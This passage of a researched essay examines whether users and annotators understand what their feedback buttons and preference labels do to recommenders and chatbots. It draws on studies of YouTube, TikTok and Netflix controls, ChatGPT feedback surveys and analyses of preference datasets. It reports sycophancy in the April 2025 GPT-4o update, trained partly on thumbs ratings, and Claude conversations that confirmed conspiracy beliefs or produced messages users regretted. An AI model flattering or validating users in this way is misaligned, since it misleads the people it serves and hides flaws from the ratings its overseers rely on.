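False theories can also lead people to correct the wrong thing. Eslami and colleagues cite research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. In fact, baby pictures filled the feed because they were popular with other users. The people who blocked their friends could predict that this would remove the pictures, but they misunderstood the cause and lost everything else those friends posted.

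Usefulness may be a good enough standard for a person adjusting her own feed, since she is the one affected by the result, but it is a worse standard for a shared chatbot. A user who believes that a thumbs-down makes the next answer more careful might be satisfied if that answer happens to be better, and never learn that her rating also went into a dataset that affects other people.

### Training a TikTok feed on purpose

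TikTok's main feed depends heavily on signals that users do not give deliberately, such as how long they watch a video, but some users still try to steer it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) summarizes research on users who chose which accounts to follow and which videos to share so that their recommendations would match their identities. They also hoped to affect what other people saw, because they thought the platform suppressed marginalized groups. Their efforts resemble labeling for a shared model more than most feed research does, because they were considering the system's effects on strangers.

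Interviews alone can't show whether such efforts work. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reviews several interview studies of TikTok users, including one with 15 people in the United States. It notes that users have trouble confirming their theories because platforms keep most recommendation algorithms private.

Researchers can learn more by running their own accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) did this and found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove a topic, although TikTok makes the option hard to find. Once the accounts stopped marking videos, the topic often returned and dominated the feed again. A user who marked a dozen videos and saw the topic vanish would have correctly predicted the direction of the change, but could easily be wrong about how long it would last. The audit did not test the interviewees' specific beliefs.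 Also, a trained language model would not drift back by itself, because its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again.

### What a thumbs-down does on Netflix

The thumbs buttons on Netflix look much like those on a chatbot. For *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems* (2020), Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler interviewed ten regular Netflix users aged 19 to 31. Each participant looked for a comedy on their own account while thinking aloud, then imagined the film had been disappointing and tried to tell Netflix so. The interviewer asked what the thumbs buttons trigger, and at the end each participant drew how they thought Netflix works.

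All ten participants, including those with little technical knowledge, gave the same sensible outline: Netflix collects data about a user, builds a profile, compares it with other profiles or compares films with one another, and produces recommendations. The details varied much more. One woman believed that her Facebook friends' viewing affected her recommendations, and that hers affected theirs. Another thought that her thumbs ratings counted for more than her viewing because she gave them so rarely. One man concluded from his own habits that viewing counted for more, and said that anyone who dislikes Adam Sandler but keeps watching his films shouldn't be surprised to see more of them.

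The beliefs about rare thumbs and about Adam Sandler are conflicting predictions about the size of a label's effect. If a rare signal counts for more, one thumbs-down might outweigh a dozen evenings spent watching Adam Sandler, but if Netflix relies mostly on what people watch, the thumbs-down hardly matters. Ngo and colleagues did not check any of these beliefs against Netflix's software. They regard the Facebook belief as an example of users crediting a system with abilities they have no real evidence for.

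Several participants based their ideas about Netflix on other services. Amazon tells shoppers that people who bought one product also bought another, and participants assumed that Netflix worked the same way. Ngo and colleagues think this led to false assumptions and made people feel powerless, because viewers can't do much about what other customers buy. Many participants felt they had little or no control even though they knew about the thumbs buttons.

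Chatbot users may borrow ideas in the same way. Someone who has used Netflix or TikTok for years could reasonably expect a thumbs-down to adjust the chatbot for her personally, but in pooled training it would make a small contribution to a model that everyone uses. This is only a guess about where chatbot users' theories come from, because Ngo and colleagues did not ask about chatbots and interviewed too few people to say how common any belief is.

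### Who gives feedback to ChatGPT, and why

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 84.2% had used at least one of the feedback features: 76% had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. These figures are a poor guide to ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and screened participants hired through Prolific, a paid research site, by asking about chatbot use and feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and about a fifth had worked in AI or a related field.

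The sample does suit a study of people who give feedback. About 78% agreed that they felt able to evaluate systems like ChatGPT and submit feedback about them, and 95% of those who had used the feedback features found them easy. But people can find the features easy to use without knowing what their feedback does to the model, and the radio listeners who had the short tutorial grew more confident without predicting any better.

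The 152 survey respondents who had written comments also answered questions about their most recent one. Their most common motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their particular use of the system and reporting technical problems. Few wrote mainly to raise a social or ethical concern, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the interface, which makes quick, individual ratings easy and gives users no way to discuss an answer with one another. That is plausible, but people may also run into more wrong answers than harmful ones.

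Among ChatGPT users who had written comments, 47% neither agreed nor disagreed that the developers had addressed their reason for commenting. Only 11% had heard back from OpenAI. Nearly half of these unusually committed users had no view on whether their comments had made any difference. Respondents could have been judging from later answers, news of updates, or the lack of a reply.

### A vote, a complaint or a lesson

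Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, observed how people understood the purpose of a feedback button. They worked with the online marketplace eBay to test a prototype feedback tool with 13 eBay users, aged 36 to 70. Each participant watched a clip of an AI feature, such as a shopping assistant, imagined that it had produced something inaccurate, biased or otherwise bad, and then tried to report the problem while thinking aloud.

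Participants readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when the imagined problem was an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When the problem was more serious, some skipped the buttons and searched the menus for a way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons were only a vote. Others thought of their feedback as something for a person to handle. They thought choosing a category would help route it to the right staff, or doubted that anyone would read it. Some immediately saw the value of their feedback for training a model.

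These ideas lead to different feedback. Someone who thinks she is voting may give a thumbs-down only to answers she dislikes overall. Someone who thinks she is complaining to staff may give one only when something needs fixing, and explain the problem in a comment. Someone who thinks she is teaching the model might give a thumbs-down to a usable answer to discourage one habit. A company that counts thumbs would record all three the same way.

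Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Even with a simple feature that produced a single item, some thought the thumbs referred to the item and others to the whole feature. The confusion grew when a reply combined text with a list of products. Suppose 100 shoppers all like the text and dislike the list. If 60 think the thumbs refer to the text and 40 think they refer to the list, the company records 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. It would probably conclude that opinion was divided, and might train the model to write differently even though everyone liked the text.

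Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. Most gave no indication of what happens to it, including whether it trains the model for all users or only adjusts results for the person who gave it. Any explanation usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, when the product might already have sent the vote. Links to more information mostly led to general policies that rarely explained what happens to feedback.

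Users often cannot tell from the product whether a thumbs-down will change the chatbot for them, for everyone or not at all. Even specialists have to guess. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, and write that they "presume" the choice will help to train a future reward model.

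Frik and colleagues recommend explaining how feedback will be used and stressing what the user will gain, such as better or more customized recommendations. But if the feedback trains a shared model, promising customized results could undermine the explanation by encouraging the belief, which people may already have learned from Netflix and TikTok, that their feedback personalizes what they see. Explanations may not have much effect anyway. Participants found the prototype's privacy notice clear, but most said it had not changed their understanding of how eBay used data, and some admitted they would be unlikely to read it in real life.

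### What people say and what they click

Neither chatbot study could compare what people said with the feedback they had given. Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to OpenAI's records, and Frik and colleagues' participants were reacting to problems they had only imagined. People may misremember how often they press a button. They may also describe theories they never use when giving feedback, or follow hunches they can't put into words. The person who likes posts and then hides them could explain why, but many habits probably have no such explanation.

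Even an honest and complete account shows only what a rater expects her labels to do to a chatbot. Researchers would have to compare trained models to learn whether she is right. Interviews are most useful before that comparison, because they reveal which mistakes are worth testing. Without them, a developer might never suspect that some people who pressed thumbs-down were rating the product list.

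### What paid annotators know about their labels

Annotators are less likely than users to think the button is for sending complaints, because they work from instructions and know that someone is collecting their judgments. They may still not know which company wants those judgments, which model the judgments will affect, or how training will use them. Such information can also get lost when it passes through the vendors that Lambert describes, who act as intermediaries between annotators and developers.

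Lodoen and Orchard review how developers choose and instruct annotators. Instructions set the criteria for a task, so one project might tell annotators to favor concise summaries and another to favor detailed ones. Developers often want annotators with a minimum level of education, or fluency in both languages for translation work. OpenAI looked for annotators with high rates of agreement, while Anthropic chose people who wrote well, hoping they would also judge answers well. None of these methods tests whether annotators can predict what their labels will do to a model, though they are reasonable ways to find people whose judgments a developer will want.

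Even with good instructions, an annotator told to favor concise summaries can't tell whether the model will be terse only when it summarizes or also when someone asks for help with a medical form. Judging by the study of photo labels, a general statement of purpose may not help much either.

Companies may have good reasons to tell annotators little. Comparisons and instructions can reveal what an unreleased model does badly, and a vendor might work for several competing developers. Telling annotators more could also bias their labels. Lodoen and Orchard cite research showing that the instructions of a dataset's creators may influence annotators, which can make a model seem to perform better than it does. For example, an annotator who knew that a developer hoped to show that its new model flatters users less might see less flattery in its responses.

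Confidentiality justifies withholding the client's name and the model's weaknesses from annotators, but not how preference training works in general, which anyone can read in a textbook. A company could explain the method to annotators and ask them to flag pairs in which the better answer also has a bad habit. The concern about bias is harder to answer, because an annotator who understands the method can also steer the model more effectively, although she could seldom do much alone.

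Annotators who are told nothing about how their labels affect a model can still form theories, as Facebook users did. They can most easily see which of their labels a reviewer accepts, so they learn about the reviewer rather than the model.

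## Evidence from feedback buttons in deployed systems

A person who clicks "Not interested" can't see which videos would have appeared in her feed if she hadn't clicked. Researchers can estimate the click's effect by comparing many users who send different signals, or by running accounts that differ only in the signal they send. They have done this mainly with video recommenders, where feedback can change one person's feed within days. Outsiders can't easily do the same with chatbot ratings, which are pooled across users, so the best evidence about those comes from the companies that run the chatbots.

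### A button that sometimes did nothing

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study, tested YouTube's feedback controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals: "Dislike," "Not interested," "Don't recommend channel," or a request to remove the video from the viewer's history. In the control group, the button sent nothing, and the sixth group never saw it.

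Mozilla's methods chapter, *Quantitative study*, covers 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them rejected a video with the button, averaging about five rejections each.

The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterward. They counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. For example, one person rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films and later got a list of the scariest opening scenes from the same channel. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs, and a machine learning model trained on their judgments estimated the similarity of the rest.

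Tubefilter (2022) reported that 39% of the pairs the assistants judged in the control group were bad, compared with 35% for both "Dislike" and "Not interested," 28% for removal from history and 22% for "Don't recommend channel." Mozilla's *Does this button work?* expresses these results as the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented: 12% for "Dislike," 11% for "Not interested," 29% for removal from history and 43% for "Don't recommend channel."

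The 39% figure greatly overstates how common unwanted videos were. For most of the study, the assistants judged pairs chosen to cover a wide range of estimated similarity, so they saw similar pairs far more often than a viewer would. Across all pairs, the model's estimate of the control group's rate was only about 2.3%. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* acknowledges the difference but argues that comparisons between the groups are still valid.

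That is probably true of the order of the controls, but the selection could have made their effects look smaller. To turn 2.3% into 39%, it would have had to make a bad pair about 27 times as likely to reach an assistant as an acceptable one. With the same selection, 22% in the "Don't recommend channel" group would correspond to about 1.0% of all recommendations, and the control would have prevented about 55% of bad recommendations instead of 43%. The same adjustment raises the figure for "Dislike" only to about 15%. Mozilla's "less than half" is therefore less certain than its finding that a dislike, YouTube's version of a thumbs-down, does very little.

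An effect that small would be nearly impossible to notice. If 23 of every 1,000 recommendations resemble a video someone rejected, a dislike that prevents 12% of them removes about three. Mozilla also found that similar recommendations became rarer over time, while the effect of the controls didn't change significantly. A volunteer whose button did nothing could therefore have seen fewer unwanted videos after a month and credited the button.

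The extension also affected how much feedback people gave. Volunteers who had the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave far more feedback than the rest. When the researchers left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clear. A company that makes a button easier to reach may therefore collect a different set of labels, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

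### Working as designed and working as expected

YouTube objected to the study. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, company spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that viewers can block a particular video or channel, but that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. She added that the study didn't account for how YouTube's systems work. Gizmodo reports that Mozilla responded that Google gives researchers too little access to learn how they work.

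Hernandez has a point about the measure. Mozilla counted any sufficiently similar video as a failure, but someone who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine might want to see others on the subject. Mozilla concedes that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic forever. It also concedes that people may have watched similar videos after rejecting one, which would give YouTube a reason to recommend more.

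The objection doesn't explain all the results, though. YouTube says that "Don't recommend channel" should stop recommendations from that channel. In the control group, about 0.4% of recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button reduced this to about 0.1% but didn't eliminate it. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this accounts for every case.

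A control can also work as designed and still surprise its users. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports a survey of 2,757 people who had installed the extension. Among those who mentioned using YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% had mixed experiences. About one in eight of the mixed group said that blocking a channel had worked but similar videos kept arriving from other channels. These people had correctly predicted the direction of the change but expected it to be broader.

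The survey can't show how common such disappointment is among YouTube users. People who install software for reporting bad recommendations are probably unhappier than most, and the researchers collected no demographic data. The survey does contain good examples of strategic feedback. Like the horror fan who ignores the comedies she likes, some respondents hid real interests to protect their feeds. They avoided videos they wanted to watch because they feared that YouTube would recommend too many similar ones. One skipped a video for fear of getting "politically extreme recommendations."

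Mozilla's summary presents the people who felt that nothing changed as simply right. But its own experiment found that every control had some effect. On average, then, these people were wrong that the buttons do nothing, though for practical purposes they were close to right about "Dislike".

### Forty clicks instead of one

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result for "Not interested." The study used 140 automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. This raised the subject's share of the account's homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times, such as clicking "Not interested" on a recommended video about the subject.

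Clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the videos on the subject from the homepage. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the share of these videos rose by 32%. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American YouTube users. Those who had used a control to remove unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Subject's videos removed from homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating |
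|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.1 |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 3.8 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.4 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones | 2.5 |

Repetition probably explains much of the gap. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, while each automated account gave the same feedback up to 40 times about one subject. The accounts had also watched only videos on that subject, and they stopped watching them once they began clicking. A real viewer may have years of history on YouTube, and may click "Not interested" on one political video and then watch another. Liu and colleagues note that Mozilla's volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons alongside the added one, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect.

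The controls also differed in scope. After 40 uses of "Don't recommend channel," the subject still took up between 10% and 24% of the homepage, and nearly all of those videos came from channels the accounts hadn't blocked. "Not interested" removed videos from other channels too. Clicking it often enough came close to filtering out a topic, which fits poorly with Hernandez's description.

In both studies, feedback had less effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla found the controls slightly less effective there than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there. YouTube may give more weight to the video being watched when it chooses these recommendations. Someone who had cleared a subject from her homepage could open one video about it, see similar ones beside it, and conclude that the button had failed.

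Each percentage for a single subject and control comes from only five accounts with ten recommendations each, so the ranking of the controls in the middle could be partly due to chance. The result for "Not interested" is more reliable because the drop was significant for all four subjects.

The survey comes close to comparing people's beliefs with measured effects. Liu and colleagues surveyed 274 people who passed the attention checks and weighted their answers to match the age and gender of adult YouTube users in the United States. About 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed, and 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel." People who had used the buttons thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better than "Not interested." Liu and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of what they measured with their accounts.

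The users' ratings match Mozilla's results quite closely. Most people probably use the buttons more like Mozilla's volunteers than like an account that clicks 40 times in a row. If so, their ratings could be accurate for the way they use the buttons and still mislead someone willing to click more often. If a button's effect changes with the number of clicks, there is no single answer to whether people understand it.

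### Does TikTok forget?

Some TikTok users complain that the "Not Interested" button doesn't remember their preferences. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that this complaint prompted the audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. The researchers built accounts around an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied their viewing histories onto new accounts. The copies started with nearly the same recommendations, so the researchers could treat each one differently and see what changed.

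In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested." The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account that had never shown interest in cooking.

The researchers then ran 15 longer experiments, five for each subject. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the subject and started watching it again. For accounts that had only skipped the videos, the subject returned in 11 of the 15 experiments, meaning it appeared significantly more often than in a matching account that kept skipping. For accounts that had used "Not Interested," it returned in five.

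The complaint is therefore partly right. The button's effect usually survived a change in behavior, but watching the videos again could override it. A user who marked cooking videos for a week and then watched a few may think TikTok forgot her instruction, when it had treated her viewing as newer evidence. The researchers take the complaints seriously, noting that a statistically significant change can still fall short of what people expect, and that their test accounts behaved more consistently than real users do.

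Users can also be wrong about what their feedback does because the system has changed since they learned about it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found that watching a video for longer now had the strongest influence on the feed, whereas the earlier studies had found that following an account mattered most. When the researchers requested their automated accounts' data from TikTok, likes and follows made on the website were missing from most of the records. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may therefore not use some of the feedback people give on the website, so a user who understands how likes normally affect the feed could still be wrong about the effect of a like made there.

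The figures from these audits don't apply to language models, but chatbot companies can also change what a button does without changing how it looks, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

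The update combined a reward signal from thumbs ratings with fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen without any change in what users liked. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from thumbs ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher, so the same ratings now help train the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

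### How the tests missed it

The automated evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch did not track sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers had only vague doubts, and although some were concerned about the model's tone and style, none specifically reported sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, so if users tend to approve of flattery, their ratings could both train the model to flatter them and help it do well in the test. To detect this, OpenAI would have needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

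In this case, the testers' unease was a better guide than the metrics. OpenAI followed the metrics and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to treating problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and comment on them directly, which could reveal problems that thumbs-up ratings don't capture.

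### What users could have foreseen

A user who knew that OpenAI trained on ratings could have predicted part of what happened. If she noticed that an answer was flattering, she might have guessed that approving of it would encourage more flattery.

A user who pressed the feedback button had no way to know that OpenAI would turn the ratings into an additional reward signal, how much weight that signal would have, or what else would change in the same update. OpenAI also had to collect the ratings before it could train on them, so some users pressed the button before the company had decided to use ratings this way. They couldn't have predicted that decision, however well they understood the chatbot.

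OpenAI knew about all these changes and could test them. It had tested many of them separately, and each had looked beneficial, but those results weren't enough to predict the combined effect. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report comparing the model with an otherwise identical version trained without the ratings.

OpenAI calls its explanation for the sycophancy an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part." It thinks user feedback likely amplified the problem, because feedback can favor more agreeable answers. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

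### Thumbs-up for answers that people may regret

OpenAI later observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In such conversations, a user's approval may be an especially poor guide to whether the answer was good for her. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work.

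The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it leaves a person with false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't her own, or actions that don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were victims of an organized conspiracy. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

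The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 while keeping the text private. The most common kind of severe potential was for distorting a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

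To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline, whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments or distorted actions. They suggest that what users like in the short term may conflict with what is good for them in the long term, but they also consider that people may have a robust desire to defer.

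The subject of the conversations could also explain some of the difference. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 80% of the relationship conversations they rate and 60% of the software conversations, whether or not the answers are disempowering. If there are equal numbers of each, and 8% of the relationship conversations and 1% of the software conversations are flagged, the flagged conversations will have a thumbs-up rate of about 78%, compared with 70% overall. Disempowerment would seem popular even though it had no effect on the ratings. A comparison with the baseline can't rule this out unless it controls for subject.

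The category is also broad, since a conversation can count as moderate if the user repeatedly asks what to do about significant decisions. Some of those users may have received good advice that they would still approve of years later. The people who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't. An AI model made the classifications, although in a validation test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale.

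The most direct evidence that approval can mislead comes from people who changed their minds. The researchers found signs that 0.048% of conversations had distorted someone's beliefs and that 0.018% had led to actions that didn't fit the person's values. The true rates may be higher, since a person who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to tell it. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." If they had pressed thumbs-up when they first saw the message, that would still be recorded as approval.

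Such a user would have needed to predict both her own later judgment and the effect of her rating on a model. Even if she had known exactly how Anthropic would use the rating, she could have recommended to everyone else the kind of answer she would soon regret. Oversight quality depends on what people would endorse on reflection, and a button beside a new answer collects their judgment before they have had much time to reflect. The study doesn't show what happened to any model trained on these ratings. Its closest test used a preference model (also called a reward model), which sometimes favored the more disempowering answer although Anthropic had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

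### Asking before the click

None of these studies asked people to predict what a button would do and then checked the prediction. Mozilla surveyed people about past attempts to control their feeds, and Liu and colleagues asked how well the buttons had worked. People who remember being disappointed may have expected too much, or expected little and been right. The records of thumbs ratings on ChatGPT and Claude show only which button a person pressed.

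Mozilla's researchers could have measured volunteers' expectations by adding one question to their extension. After a volunteer rejected a video, they could have told her which signal the extension was about to send and asked how many similar videos she expected to see in the next week. They already had the recommendations to check her answer against, and the control group would have shown how many similar videos would have disappeared anyway.

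To test whether users of a shared chatbot can predict the effect of their ratings, the company would have to ask a sample of them what they expect their ratings to encourage, then train one model with those ratings and an otherwise identical one without them. If most users expected more accurate answers but the model trained on their ratings was mainly more agreeable, the company would know that those users had misjudged the effect. It could run this test before releasing the model.

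## What preference datasets reward, and whether their raters meant it

Outsiders can study public datasets of preference pairs to work out which qualities the chosen answers tend to share, even though they can't retrain ChatGPT without its users' ratings. Finding out whether raters meant to encourage those qualities is harder, because raters usually don't give reasons for their labels.

### Describing a dataset in words

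Researchers have often picked a quality, such as length or politeness, and checked whether raters preferred it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require choosing the qualities in advance.

Software turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then learns to approximate each difference by combining a few recurring patterns, called features. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active in each pair.

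Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis." Another model uses that description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if those judgments correlate with the feature's values.

The last step tests whether each feature predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length)

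Here "feature" is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, "length" is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function. The fitted β shows how well the feature predicts choices after controlling for length. Without this control, a feature could look popular just because raters like long answers.

Only the last step uses the labels, to find which preferences the raters expressed. The earlier steps find which preferences the dataset can measure, based on how its paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, raters can't teach a reward model anything about formality, however much they care about it.

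The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content. An annotator who followed the instruction equally well in both would therefore have taught a model different things.

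### Rejected refusals and unwanted green advice

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. The descriptions therefore cover much, but not all, of what a reward model can learn from these labels.

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. The strongest preference in data from the site was against refusals, which lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content.

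Those visitors probably meant their choices, since someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden material usually wants it. But we can't tell from their votes whether they wanted to make a shared model less safe. To test the effect, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no significant loss on other tests.

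In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

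Suppose an annotator asks for birthday party ideas and rejects an answer about compostable plates. Her choice is reasonable, but a reward model trained on many such choices could also give lower scores to environmental advice when someone asks how to cut a factory's emissions. To predict this, she would need to know how often the other pairs contained irrelevant environmental advice, and whether the reward model could distinguish it from relevant advice.

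Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. Annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant responses, which in this dataset often gave environmental advice. But a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects the rater's reason, as happened with flattery in the citation example.

An annotator's own preference can also be a poor guide to the result. Annotators for Community Alignment generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If one of that 18% expected her labels to produce a model that wrote in paragraphs, she would probably be wrong, because the other annotators' labels would outweigh hers. Developers also often combine datasets, which can conflict. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning in the Chatbot Arena data but lower it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's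 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

### When annotators explain their choices

Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active in each pair. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

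The result is less impressive after a rough adjustment for chance. If explanations that don't truly refer to an active feature still match one a third of the time by luck, about 41% of all explanations truly refer to one. The annotators who wrote the other 59% could still have had insight, because many explanations were short or vague, and an annotator may have had a good reason that none of the features covered.

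A match shows that the annotator mentioned a real difference between the answers, but not that this difference decided her choice, since an active feature may have little or no effect on which answer wins. She could also have chosen on instinct and then looked for a reason in the text. Even an annotator who correctly explains one choice may have no idea what thousands of choices will teach a model. The match rate is therefore modest evidence that raters know what they are responding to, and hardly any evidence about feedback legibility.

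### Small preferences that apply to many pairs

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mostly test a preset list of traits, although their software can also suggest new ones. An AI model judges which answer in each pair shows a trait more, and the software compares its judgments with the raters' choices. It summarizes the comparison as

strength = (2p − 1) × relevance,

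where relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more, and p is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose that answer.

In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) were the traits with the highest strength, followed by factual correctness (0.11). Refusing to answer had a strength of only −0.05, which seems to conflict with the strong dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found.

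The two results are compatible because strength also depends on how often the two answers differ in a trait. If one answer is wordier in 80% of pairs and the wordier one wins 60% of those, verbosity has a strength of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If one answer refuses in 10% of pairs and the refusal wins 25% of those, refusal has a strength of −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05. A rater would easily notice that she disliked refusals, but might not notice that she chose the wordier answer 60% of the time.

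Findeis and colleagues also compared annotators who labeled the same 10,000 conversations in a dataset called MultiPref. Every set of labels favored verbosity, with a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 in the set from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI models may follow simpler rules than experts.

The researchers point out that annotators may not have intended to encourage the traits their data selects for. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. We can't tell from the dataset alone whether annotators preferred the length itself or the information.

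### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. *ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

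Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each answer agreed with it. The paper measured the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim than its rival did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

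| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
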